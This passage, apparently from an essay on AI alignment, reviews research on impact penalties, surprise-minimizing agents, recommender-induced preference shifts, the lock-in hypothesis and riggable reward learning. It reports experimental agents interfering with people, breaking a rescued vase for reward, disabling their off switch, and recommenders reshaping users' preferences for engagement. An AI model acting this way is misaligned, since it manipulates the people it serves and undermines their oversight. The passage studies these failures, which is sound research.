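distance = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

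Here R(x, s) is how easily the agent could get from x to s. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, so the penalty goes up. If the dish sits uneaten beside the belt, the agent can still reach those states. The researchers meant the penalty to preserve options, and the agent preserved them by keeping the person from eating.

On a scale where 0 means interference and 1 means the desired behaviour, both measures scored 0, averaged over 20 runs. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so the penalties had caused the interference. The third measure considers only how easily the agent could get back to the starting state. It did not produce interference, but only because the agent could never get back there whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and did not affect the agent's choices.

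An agent can interfere without steering. It prevents the meal because the meal is a change, and no value question depends on whether the person eats. But value questions often arise from changes, such as a new medical technique or a new kind of household. If a housing programme were penalised for departures from its starting state, and there were no group applications when it started, it would have a reason to keep them at zero.

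*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) explains that penalties on changing the world assume people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. That is an argument for keeping the world as it is, since a vase that is still standing probably matters to someone. The present state of a town contains information about what residents wanted in the past, but much less about questions they have never faced, and a penalty on change would keep those questions from arising.

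Other baselines avoid interference but have problems of their own.

| Baseline | The agent compares the world with | Known problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the start | It prevents changes made by others |
| Inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | It may undo its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped its last action | Skipping an action may itself be dangerous |

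The inaction baseline produced near-perfect behaviour with the sushi. But in a second environment, Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken without the agent, so breaking it brought the world closer to the baseline. Stepwise inaction prevented both faults in these tests. But a driver who does nothing for a moment on a winding road will crash, so any penalty based on a comparison with doing nothing can leave serious harm unpenalised.

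A baseline that is better in one respect can be worse in another. When agents could disable their own off switch, those with a starting-state baseline left it alone, but some versions of the penalty with an inaction baseline led agents to disable it.

### SafeLife

Krakovna and colleagues designed the sushi environment to make interference easy to see. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) found something similar in a larger and less predictable setting. SafeLife is a grid world that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves through the grid, adding and removing cells. It earns points for creating patterns in marked places or removing unwanted ones, then heads for an exit. Other patterns don't affect its reward, and the experiment tests whether the agent leaves them intact.

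Some levels also contain *spawners*, which randomly create new living cells next to themselves. Depending on the rules around them, these cells can grow and spread, so a level with spawners never settles down by itself.

Wainwright and Eckersley trained neural-network agents with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. Restoring a cell cancelled its penalty. They chose the starting state as the baseline partly because the agent then doesn't need a simulation of what would have happened without it. Nobody has such a simulation for a real town, which is one reason designers might settle for a comparison with the past.

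In levels without spawners, a moderate penalty gave a reasonable compromise between performance and safety, although the agents still did a lot of damage. Larger penalties made them do almost nothing. In levels with spawners, the penalty led agents to destroy newly formed patterns to bring the grid closer to its original state, and they harmed these patterns more than agents with no penalty did. Wainwright and Eckersley report that in an otherwise empty region, such an agent would destroy the spawners rather than let them create anything.

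An agent that removes the source of new cells no longer has to remove each cell as it forms. Withdrawing large homes once, instead of discouraging each group of applicants, has the same advantage. SafeLife shows that agents can learn this kind of solution from a simple penalty. But the spawners are random processes with no wishes or plans, and the agents had no one to consult, so the experiment does not show an agent choosing destruction over asking.

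These results date from 2018 and 2019 and come from small agents in grid worlds. Later work has concentrated on better baselines. In their 2021 review, Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent should sometimes undo its own effects. For example, an agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again before the wind knocks over a vase. The stepwise baseline gives the agent no credit for closing the door, and they conclude that the field still needs a new baseline. They add that in chaotic surroundings almost any action changes everything that follows, so a penalty may stop the agent from acting at all. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline, partly because a starting-state baseline might penalize changes that the agent did not cause. Researchers thus recognize interference as a design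 fault, but the experiments show only that a particular penalty produces it, not how common it is in systems trained in other ways.

### Rewarding an agent for familiar states

Side-effect penalties can produce a preference for an unchanging world unintentionally, but *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) makes that preference the whole objective. The method, short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, gives an agent more reward for states that resemble those it has already experienced.

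The agent keeps a statistical model of the states it has visited during the current episode, such as one game of Tetris. At each step its reward is

r = log p(s),

where p(s) is the probability that the model gave to the new state s before seeing it. A state with a probability of 0.9 earns about −0.1, and one with a probability of 0.1 earns about −2.3. The agent then updates its model to include the new state. It can therefore improve its score by returning to familiar states, or by making some state so common that it becomes familiar. In the long run the second method often requires changing the surroundings. Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that stands outside in changing weather. Building a shelter exposes it to unfamiliar states for a while, but afterwards it can sit in an environment that hardly changes.

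They tested the method in surroundings that become disorderly if the agent does nothing useful. In Tetris, pieces pile up, and in two scenarios based on the video game Doom, enemies throw fireballs. Simulated humanoid robots had to keep their balance at the edge of a cliff, on a treadmill, or on a pedestal while objects struck them. In a haunted house, enemies pursued the agent until it found a room they could not enter.

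Many of the agents played well even though they received no points for it. After training, the Tetris agent never lost a game and matched an agent trained directly on avoiding losses. The Doom agents learned to dodge fireballs, and the robots fell less often. Agents trained to seek novelty did badly because they built increasingly varied piles of blocks or jumped off the cliff. In the haunted house, an agent with an added incentive to explore accepted more surprise at first to reach the safe room, where little would surprise it.

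These agents reshape their situations to make them predictable, and some look ahead to do so. But they are rewarded for predictability from the beginning, so the experiments cannot show that an agent with another objective would develop the same preference. The experiments do show that the preference is easy to learn and can look like competence. Nobody objects when an agent clears a row of blocks, so Tetris would not reveal a difference between keeping order and suppressing something people cared about.

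Berseth and colleagues suggest that surprise minimization could also make other objectives safer by discouraging unusual behaviour that the designers probably did not intend. Inverse reward design is motivated by the same hope. But a surprising state can come from an agent's mistake or from a person doing something new, and log p(s) is low in both cases.

### The dark room

A well-known objection to surprise minimization is that it should make an agent find a dark, quiet room and stay in it, since nothing surprising happens there. The objection arose in neuroscience, in response to Karl Friston's *free energy principle*, which holds that living things act to keep surprise low. The principle also inspired SMiRL. If the objection is right, an agent that minimizes surprise would be useless, but it would leave people alone.

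In a 2012 article on the dark-room problem, Friston, Thornton and Clark reply that surprise depends on what a creature expects. An animal's body and evolutionary history lead it to expect food, warmth and movement. If it stayed in a dark room, it would soon starve, and starving is very surprising for an animal of its kind, so it goes out to look for food.

The reply works for creatures with firm expectations of that sort. The basic form of SMiRL has none, because it learns its expectations anew in each episode from what it encounters. An agent that spent long enough in the dark room would come to expect it. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that the method may find trivial solutions in static surroundings, and they chose unstable environments for their tests. To check this choice, they compared how disorderly each environment became under agents that sought surprise, avoided it, or acted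 at random. Most of the Atari games they examined were too stable, and they expected the method to perform poorly in them.

They also gave agents expectations in advance. A simulated robot whose model started with examples of walking learned to walk faster and fell less often. In Tetris, they loaded the model with a picture of a checkerboard, and the agent arranged the falling blocks to resemble it.

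This version of the agent escapes the dark room, but it is a greater concern for other people. It has a fixed picture of how things should look, and it acts to make the world match. Suppose a housing programme based its expectations on twenty years of applications from families and single people. The first joint application from four friends would be surprising, and so would the second if the programme gave its old records enough weight. If the programme's only aim were to avoid surprise, it could ignore its post, but if it expected a steady flow of ordinary applications, it would have to keep them coming.

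### Steadier office workers

*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to people's behaviour, though only in simulation. An AI sets hourly electricity prices for the workers in an office building to move their consumption to times when grid power is cheap. Each day the AI announces prices, the simulated workers adjust their use of laptops, chargers and other devices, and the AI receives a reward for lowering the building's costs.

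Arnold and colleagues added a SMiRL reward:

total reward = energy reward + α × log p(s)

Here s is the workers' hour-by-hour energy consumption on a given day. Arnold and colleagues explain that minimizing surprise therefore means minimizing how much this consumption changes from day to day. They want this because stable prices spare workers from having to make sense of an erratic system, and because steady behaviour makes the controller's job easier to learn.

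With α at about 0.12, the best setting, the controller needed roughly 50,000 training steps instead of 110,000 to learn a policy that saved equally well. The workers' consumption was also more regular throughout. With α at 0.25 or above, the controller did worse than one with no surprise term, because rewarding too much regularity interfered with the original task.

The simulated workers used a lot of power just before the expensive hours began. Arnold and colleagues note that such peaks would be bad for the grid if many buildings had them, and explain that the simulation left this harm out. A real office would have other losses that the reward doesn't count. For example, someone who starts work late because of childcare, or who changes shifts every week, makes consumption less predictable, and neither term of the reward includes the value of that flexibility to them.

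Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to an AI steering people, because the controller gains directly when the workers' behavior becomes more regular. But the workers are simulated by a few lines of code that respond to prices in a fixed way. They cannot complain or move to another office, and they have no opinions for the controller to change. The study proposes using the method in an experiment with real workers but does not report one.

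### Places that people reshape for machines

People have long made their surroundings more uniform to suit machines, without any machine choosing this. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this *enveloping*. In industrial robotics, a robot's envelope is the space in which it can work successfully, and engineers build that space around the robot's abilities. Floridi's standard example is the dishwasher. Engineers built a closed box in which a very simple machine can wash dishes, rather than a robot that stands at the sink and washes them as a person would. People learned to load the box and to buy dishwasher-safe plates.

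Floridi argues that much of what looks like progress in machine intelligence comes from people adapting the world to fit machines' limited abilities. In *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), he compares this to a marriage in which one partner is hard-working but inflexible and the other is adaptable but increasingly lazy. Because the adaptable partner makes all the adjustments, the inflexible one ends up shaping the household.

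The dishwasher has no objective that is better met when people buy tougher plates, so enveloping is not evidence of whether an AI would choose to simplify its surroundings. It does show that simple surroundings are very useful to whoever runs a machine, and that people will often provide them willingly, through a series of small changes made for convenience. An AI whose objective favored more uniform surroundings might need to do little more than recommend them.

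Self-driving cars brought the issue to public attention in 2018. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and board member of the self-driving company Drive.ai, argued that safety depended on more than the quality of the AI. When asked about unusual situations, such as a person on a pogo stick in the road, he suggested that companies work with governments to ask people to behave lawfully and considerately. Drive.ai's vans in Texas were bright orange and had screens with messages for pedestrians, so that people would recognize them and know what to expect.

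The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected strongly. He complained that the industry had promised cars that would eliminate traffic deaths, and that this promise now seemed to depend on everybody else changing how they behaved. Ng's supporters could reply that every new vehicle has required some adjustment, and that people already learn to behave predictably around trains. They disagreed partly about engineering, but also about who should bear the burden of a machine's limitations, which data about pedestrians can't settle.

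Companies and their advisers had the motive in this case, because a car that has to handle fewer kinds of behaviour costs less to develop. They, not the cars, were weighing a form of the choice between steering and asking. Ng made his proposal openly, so Brooks could answer it. An AI that reached the same conclusion while optimizing traffic flow might add fences and move the crossings without proposing it first.

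Self-driving companies have since made progress without retraining pedestrians. By 2025, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was carrying paying passengers without a human driver on ordinary streets in several American cities. One of them was San Francisco, even though California had relaxed its jaywalking rules in 2023. Waymo relied instead on limiting its cars to areas it had mapped in detail.

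## Changing what people want, or making them agree

An AI can also make value questions rarer by changing the people who would raise them. Building only small flats doesn't change what residents want, at least at first, so someone who wanted to live with friends can still want to, and can complain. A *preference shift* is a change in what people want caused by a system's behaviour. Most research on preference shifts concerns recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or products to show each user.

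### Russell's argument about predictable users

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, set out the best-known version of the concern in *Human Compatible* (2019). Social media companies typically design recommenders to maximize the chance that a user clicks on what appears. A recommender can raise that chance by learning what people like and showing it to them. Russell argues that it can do better by changing people's preferences to make them more predictable, because it can then supply items they are very likely to click on. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in their clicks. A recommender could therefore get more clicks by making people more extreme, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

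Invented figures show how a recommender could get more clicks by changing a user's interests. Suppose a user with varied interests clicks on 30% of the items she sees, and would click on 60% if she cared about a single political cause. Changing her interests takes 50 recommendations, and she clicks on only 10% of those. The recommender gets 10 fewer clicks during the change than it otherwise would have, then 30 more for every 100 items, so it makes up the loss after another 34 items.

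The argument holds only if recommendations can change what people want, some of the resulting preferences are easier to predict or satisfy, and training can find a way to produce them.

Some preferences plausibly suit a recommender better than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that more content may exist for some tastes, and that strong tastes may produce more engagement than mild ones. It is less clear how much recommendations change people's tastes. Someone who discovers a new channel may click more often only because she now knows it exists.

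Even if recommendations can change people's tastes, training may not teach a recommender to do so. A company may gain so much from matching people's existing tastes that the small, noisy benefit of changing them never shows up in the data. Training also has to credit a recommendation with clicks that come much later. Recommenders have traditionally been designed to serve users' current wishes, but Carroll and colleagues report a growing trend towards optimizing long-term engagement with reinforcement learning, including work by YouTube and Meta.

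People can be predictable without agreeing with each other. A recommender that serves each user separately can do well in a population split into two hostile camps, as long as it knows which camp each user belongs to. The housing programme needs one rule for the whole town, so such a split would make its value question harder. Russell's argument explains why an AI might make individuals more predictable, but an AI that depended on rulings that apply to everyone would gain more from making people alike.

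### Recommenders with simulated users

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) trained a recommender on simulated users with Q-learning, a standard method in which a system estimates the long-run reward of each action. The recommender learned to choose media in ways that shifted the users' content preferences. Evans and Kasirzadeh analyse the mechanism with the same kind of causal diagram that Everitt and colleagues use to identify control incentives.

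Two years before the paper on Bob and the conspiracy theories, Carroll and colleagues, a group that included Russell, built a fuller simulation. They represented each user's preference, u, as a direction, measured in degrees around a circle. An item of content, x, also has a direction, and the user's engagement with it is u · x, which is highest when the two directions match. At each step the recommender shows a *slate*, meaning a selection of items, and the user picks one with probability

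P(x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × exp(β u · x).

The higher β is, the more consistently a user picks what she likes, and the easier her choices are to predict. At a low β they are close to random. Carroll and colleagues made β depend on where on the circle a user's preference lies, with peaks at 80°, where it is 1, and 270°, where it is 4. All the users' preferences started near 130°.

The users' preferences also change. Carroll and colleagues simulated this with a model from economics in which people drift towards convenient preferences. The simulated users predict future slates from the ones they have seen, then adopt preferences that such content would satisfy, while giving some weight to what they want now.

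A company cannot observe preferences directly, so the researchers tested whether it could estimate them from clicks, before releasing a new recommender:

1. They collected 10,000 histories, each ten steps long, of simulated users choosing from the slates of several other recommenders.
2. They trained a neural network to predict each user's next choice. The network had to do this by first estimating the user's preference, which the formula above then turned into a predicted choice.
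3. To try out a new recommender, they drew a preference from the network's estimate, let the new recommender pick a slate, and drew a choice.
4. They added that choice to the history and repeated the process.

This approach predicted preferences almost as well as a method that was given the rules for how preferences changed. It also worked reasonably well when the researchers gave the network a somewhat wrong formula for choices.

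They then trained two recommenders, a *myopic* one that maximized engagement at the current step and a long-horizon one that maximized it over the whole sequence. The long-horizon recommender drove users strongly away from their initial preferences and concentrated them in one region of the circle. The myopic recommender had a similar but much weaker effect.

### Safe shifts

Standard engagement scores don't count changes in a user's preferences as good or bad. Carroll and colleagues observe that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still seem to perform well, as long as the user stayed engaged. They listed a few changes they were willing to trust, called *safe shifts*, and treated large departures from them as suspicious, without trying to define which changes are bad.

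One standard for safe preferences was the user's initial preferences, unchanged. The other was the preferences she would have developed if she had seen random slates, a change the researchers call a *natural* shift. They regard random slates as a rough approximation to having no recommender. For each standard, they estimated how much engagement the items she chose would have given her under the safe preferences. A big gap between this estimate and her actual engagement indicates that the recommender has changed her preferences.

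They also trained penalized versions of both recommenders, which maximized the sum of all three scores. These are the average totals over a sequence:

| Recommender | Engagement | Same items, by initial preferences | Same items, by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
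| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalized long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, so someone who looked only at engagement would have chosen it. But its users ended up choosing items that had slightly negative value according to the preferences they started with.

The penalty kept users' preferences much closer to both standards. By Carroll and colleagues' own figures, it also cut the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30%, to below that of the ordinary myopic one. They describe this loss as slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

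The penalty still worked when the researchers had to rely on estimated preferences throughout. The estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but understated how bad the worst one was. That recommender, an unpenalized long-horizon one trained on the network's simulated users, had a true sum of 3.36 and an estimated sum of 7.17. For the penalized version, the two sums were close, at 15.52 and 15.15.

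The two standards correspond to the baselines used in side-effect penalties and share some of their faults. A recommender that tried only to preserve its users' initial preferences would have a reason to stop them from changing their minds on their own, which is a form of interference. Carroll and colleagues recognize this and add the natural standard partly to offset it. But seeing random content is not the same as having no recommender, and the resulting preferences may not be better for the user.

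The simulation shows an incentive and an algorithm that acts on it, in a world the researchers designed for the purpose. They made some preferences more predictable than others, gave users a tendency to adapt, and chose conditions in which the long-horizon recommender would exploit both. They state that real settings may not have these properties. The simulation is therefore not evidence of how easily real people change.

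Preferences can also shift when the system has no incentive to shift them. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) models a common type of recommender that treats each user's tastes as fixed. Such a system cannot represent changing those tastes, so any change it causes is a side effect. The weaker shift under the myopic recommender is probably also a side effect, because that system gained nothing from the preferences its users would have later.

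### Field experiments on social media feeds

Academics worked with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to run several large experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. The experiments provide evidence on whether a feed can change people at all.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 consenting Facebook users. For three months, half of them saw less from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such content made up 36.2% of their feeds, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Surveys after the election measured eight outcomes, including ideological extremity and *affective polarization*, which is hostility towards supporters of the other party. None changed measurably, and the researchers could confidently rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

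The participants' behaviour also suggests that they already had their tastes before the study. People with the altered feed were more likely than the control group to react to a like-minded post when they saw one. Nyhan and colleagues conclude that what people see on social media may reflect their identity more than it shapes their views.

In a companion experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the ranking algorithm with a feed that showed the newest posts first. People spent much less time on both platforms, so the algorithm was clearly good at holding attention. But their political attitudes and knowledge did not change significantly over three months. A third experiment, which cut the amount of reshared content, also left attitudes unchanged, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social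 media polarizes us overblown?*

After the election, Facebook temporarily changed its algorithm as an emergency measure to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and colleagues did not account for these changes, so their comparison was partly with an algorithm that was unusually strict about misinformation. This criticism concerns what people saw and does not show that their attitudes changed.

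Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) report a positive result in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They built a tool that rearranges a person's feed without the platform's cooperation, and 1,256 people used it on X (formerly Twitter) for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model picked out posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and the tool changed their position in the feed, which altered affective polarization. The Facebook experiment had reduced everything from like-minded sources, including holiday photographs, so this tool may have had an effect because it targeted specific posts.

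These experiments test a recommender's ability to change people, and they generally suggest that changing a feed shifts political attitudes little or not at all over weeks or months. They are much weaker evidence against Russell's argument than they may appear. Participants had often used the platforms for years, and Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure effects that had built up before the experiment. For ethical reasons, they reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and an increase might not have an equal and opposite effect. The most important limitation is that the experiments measured political attitudes. A recommender could make someone's clicks more predictable by narrowing her tastes in cooking or gossip, and these surveys would not have detected it.

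Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, measured something closer to the right outcome, but without an experiment. He analysed Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 with a measure called *Barrier-to-Exit*. It adds up a user's activity in a category, such as thrillers, from when her ratings show an unusually strong liking for it until they show an unusually weak one. A high total means that she had to rate a lot of books before her change of taste was visible. The barrier rose significantly over the period, as we would expect if the recommender had made it harder for users to change their minds.

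But the data contain ratings and no recommendations, so they cannot show that Amazon's system caused the rise. Rystrøm also doubts whether the measure captures difficulty. The measure is defined only for people who changed, about 50,000 of the 15 million in the data, so it would leave out a reader whom the recommender had kept on thrillers permanently. Rystrøm also reviews earlier work on a film site, where users saw a slightly narrower range of films over time, but the range narrowed less for those who followed the recommendations.

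Studies of this kind also often measure different things under the same name. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, say that the evidence for all three popular ideas is mixed and that definitions vary from paper to paper. No field study described here establishes that a recommender learned to make its users predictable.

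### The lock-in hypothesis

A recommender tailors its choices to each user, whereas a language model learns mostly from its users as a group and gives them all answers from the same source. So if a language model changes people, it may make them more alike. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that this happens through a loop. People express opinions to a model, developers train the next version on what people said, and people hear their own opinions back as though from an independent adviser. Eventually one set of beliefs dominates and others disappear, which the researchers call *lock-in*.

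Their mathematical model has N − 1 people and one AI, all estimating an unknown number. Each person makes noisy private measurements and tells the AI their current estimate. The AI combines the estimates and announces the result, which each person combines with their own. The AI gives people's reports a weight of λ₁, and people give the AI's announcement a weight of λ₂. The group's beliefs fail to reach the truth, with certainty, when

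(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1.

The cause is double counting. A person's estimate is already part of the AI's announcement, but the person treats the announcement as fresh evidence. Everyone becomes more confident, the AI learns from their confidence, and early errors grow faster than new measurements can correct them. With 100 people, this happens once both weights exceed 0.1. Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust an adviser less as the crowd behind it grows, which would weaken the loop. Fact-checking would also weaken it, as would knowledge that the model gains independently of its users.

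The model is about questions of fact, which have correct answers. Whether friends ought to count as a household may not have one, so the proof doesn't show that a town would get it wrong. But the same double counting could turn a slight majority into near-unanimity.

Qiu and colleagues then used sentences instead of numbers. They gave 100 copies of a small language model opinions taken from a Reddit forum where people debate their views. In each round, another copy, posing as an expert, read everyone's statements and sent them all a summary, and the 100 copies updated their opinions. One of the four topics was whether people would remember Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a US Supreme Court justice, as a failure to her own ideals because she did not retire when ill. Opinions on this topic started in two clusters, averaging about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds, they had gathered near 0.9.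 Opinions on all four topics ended near one extreme or the other.

The expert had no goal that agreement would serve, so the convergence was a side effect. The agents were also language models instructed to consult the expert, with a fixed level of trust in it. They received no new evidence from anywhere else, whereas real people also get information from friends and newspapers.

### Diversity in real conversations

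Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad groups towards the root. Most of their tests used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

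To measure diversity, they draw two concepts at random from people's messages and find the smallest branch of the tree that contains both. If the tree has T concepts and the branch has B, then

diversity = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log T.

The score is 1 if the two concepts typically have nothing in common except the root, and 0 if they are always identical. In a tree of a million concepts, it would be 0.5 if the smallest branch containing each pair always held a thousand concepts. Unlike a simple count of topics, the score reflects that two kinds of prayer are closer to each other than either is to a tax.

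Diversity in these value-laden concepts fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among users of GPT-3.5, a cheaper model. More strikingly, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three of the site's switches to a new model version for which there was enough data. Other influences on conversations, such as the seasons or the mix of users, usually change gradually, so a sharp bend on the date of a switch suggests that the new version contributed to it.

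The result depends partly on the measure. For one of the three switches, most of the alternative measures showed no significant change, and one weakly suggested an increase. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity. All six measures then indicated less diversity after the switches, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

Even if the bends are real, the loop may not explain them. A new version may attract people who want help with the tasks it does better. It may also refuse more requests or ask different follow-up questions, which would change what people type without changing what they think. Users may also have moved some of their work from one model to another, which Qiu and colleagues raise as a possible explanation for the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They acknowledge that they do not know why the drops occurred,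 and suggest an experiment in which a browser extension alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen people, much as Piccardi and colleagues altered feeds.

WildChat offers early field evidence of homogenization, a loss of variety in what a population thinks, wants or says. The evidence comes from what people typed to models that OpenAI has since replaced. It does not show that anyone's values changed, or that a model gained from the change.

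### Shared advice and persuasion

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) reviews controlled studies in which people used generative AI for stories and other creative work. The AI often made each person's output better or more novel, but it made different people's outputs more alike. Writers could see that the help was useful but not that others were receiving similar ideas. This too is a side effect, and what people write with a chatbot doesn't necessarily reflect what they want in life.

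A shared adviser could have larger effects if people let it make decisions for them. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno define *AI delegation* as adopting a model's recommendation or framing in an important decision with little checking, comparison or thought. Asking only for background information doesn't count. They acknowledge that nobody knows how common delegation is, since most studies rely on people's stated intentions or self-reports instead of observing their decisions.

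The resulting loss of variety might also be hard to undo. Developers can keep AI-generated text from spoiling their training data by filtering it out and collecting new writing from people, but this only works if people's choices are still independent of AI. If applicants in a town all got similar AI advice about how to live, a new survey of applicants would collect answers that people wrote themselves but that the advice had already influenced.

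Convergence is not inevitable. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno note that people ask different questions, use different models and sometimes reject advice, and that a chatbot may introduce someone to a way of life that nobody nearby has tried. They think the danger is greatest where a few companies supply similar models and people act directly on the answers.

Controlled trials cited by Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno found that language models can be at least as persuasive as people in changing someone's stated position. The difference from the Facebook results is plausibly due to the method, since a ranking algorithm can only rearrange what others have posted, whereas a chatbot can reply to the particular reason a person gives. But in a typical trial, the experimenters tell the model what to argue for. The result therefore shows that a model is able to persuade people, and leaves open whether training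 on some other objective would lead it to do so.

No single study has shown an AI changing what real people want, or making them agree, because its own objective gave it an incentive to. Simulated recommenders have had that incentive, but their users were artificial. Chatbots have influenced real people, but they were instructed to. The signs of growing sameness come from systems with no known incentive to produce it.

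### When nobody disagrees any more

Getting people to agree is an especially troublesome route because it removes both their unmet wish and their complaint about it. Suppose 40 of 100 applicants in the invented town would like to share a house. If the programme builds only one-person flats, those 40 can object. If it also advises all the applicants for a year, until only 5 still want to share, satisfaction would rise from 60% to 95%, even if everyone answered the survey truthfully. But the flats would still suit only 60 of the applicants by the wishes they had a year earlier.

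Asking people then offers no protection. The programme could ask residents about households, and they could sincerely answer that there is nothing to decide. Even the uncertain AI in an assistance game could take this as confirmation and become less uncertain, for the same reason that applications fell.

Something similar can happen within one person. The essay *The self-unalignment problem* describes people as collections of parts that want different things. For example, a woman might ask an assistant to make her more productive at work, though she also cares about friends, family, sport and art, which compete with work for her attention. If the assistant makes her stop caring about them, she gets what she asked for and no longer feels the conflict. The essay suggests that a capable learner might raise people's approval by changing the balance among their parts in this way.

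An AI may change what people want without persuading them, just by removing options. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He calls a preference *adaptive* if someone has it because other things are out of reach. The person does not choose this adjustment, and Elster contrasts it with deliberately training oneself to want something else. Residents of a town without large houses may slowly stop wanting them, and the simulated users in Carroll and colleagues' experiment adapted similarly to their slates. Elster asks why anyone should judge a social arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants if the arrangement has shaped those wants.

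One objection to a rule against changing people's preferences is that it would forbid teaching. Schools, friends and good arguments change what people want all the time, and a council debate about households would be pointless if it couldn't change anyone's view.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, raise this point against Carroll and colleagues. Ashton and Franklin note that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. He would welcome a recommender that changed his taste, but a penalty based on random slates could count the change as harmful. They propose that recommenders learn people's *meta-preferences*, or preferences about their own preferences. A recommender might also warn users how an item could change them and ask for their consent, much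 as film ratings warn viewers about content.

This separates many welcome changes from unwelcome ones, but Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could try to change the meta-preferences too. *The self-unalignment problem* describes a further difficulty. A person may have several stable combinations of preferences and meta-preferences, and with any of them she would approve of the preferences she has. The applicant who wants to live with friends may be glad she wants that, and a year later be equally glad that she has outgrown it.

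Elster offers one way to tell adaptation from learning. An adaptive preference tends to reverse when the missing option comes back, while someone who has tried two ways of life and learned which she prefers will usually keep that preference when both are available again. The town could run this test by offering a few large houses and seeing whether groups apply for them. But it would need a reason to build them, and a survey wouldn't provide one, because every resident would truthfully say they preferred a flat.

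## Finding out what people value and settling it for them

An accurate survey may not show whether the programme found out what residents wanted or caused them to want it, because the answers look the same in both cases. The difference must lie in how the answers arose, and two groups of researchers have tried to define it. Those who study AIs that learn their own objective ask whether the AI's actions affect which objective it learns. Those who study predictions that change what they predict ask whether a model is accurate because it described people correctly to begin with or because people changed to match it.

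### Learning an objective by asking

The post *learning and manipulating learning* uses a coin to show how hard it is to distinguish learning a result from choosing it. Someone flips the coin and leaves it on a rock. An AI can visit it in an hour, and must predict what it will show an hour after that. The AI starts at even odds, looks at the coin, and becomes certain. If the AI can also turn the coin over during its visit, its last look still predicts the result perfectly. Its probabilities therefore change in the same way as before, even though it chose the result.

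Armstrong and colleagues define the difference with the example of a child who asks a parent for career advice. Each parent will say either "banker" or "doctor", and the first answer the child hears fixes its objective. Rewards come more easily to bankers, so the child gets 10 if its objective is to be a banker and 1 if its objective is to be a doctor. The definitions use five symbols:

- h is a history, the complete record of what the child does and observes.
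- π is a policy, the rule by which the child chooses its actions.
- μ is an environment, a description of how the world would respond to any action. In one environment, for example, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor".
- ξ is the child's prior, the probabilities it gives to the environments at the outset.
- ρ is the learning process, which gives each possible reward function R a probability P(R | h, ρ) after history h.

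A learning process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function is the same whatever the learner does:

Σₕ P(h | π, ξ) × Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R is the same for every policy π.

Adding reward functions makes sense because each is a list of values, one for every outcome. Half of one plus half of another gives each outcome the average of its two values. The condition must also hold from any point partway through a history. If it fails, the process is riggable.

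A process is *uninfluenceable* if the objective depends only on facts about the environment, and the history matters only as evidence about those facts. Formally, there must be a rule η that assigns reward functions to environments, such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ).

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The child always adopts the first answer it hears, but the class this rule belongs to depends on what the child believes about its parents.

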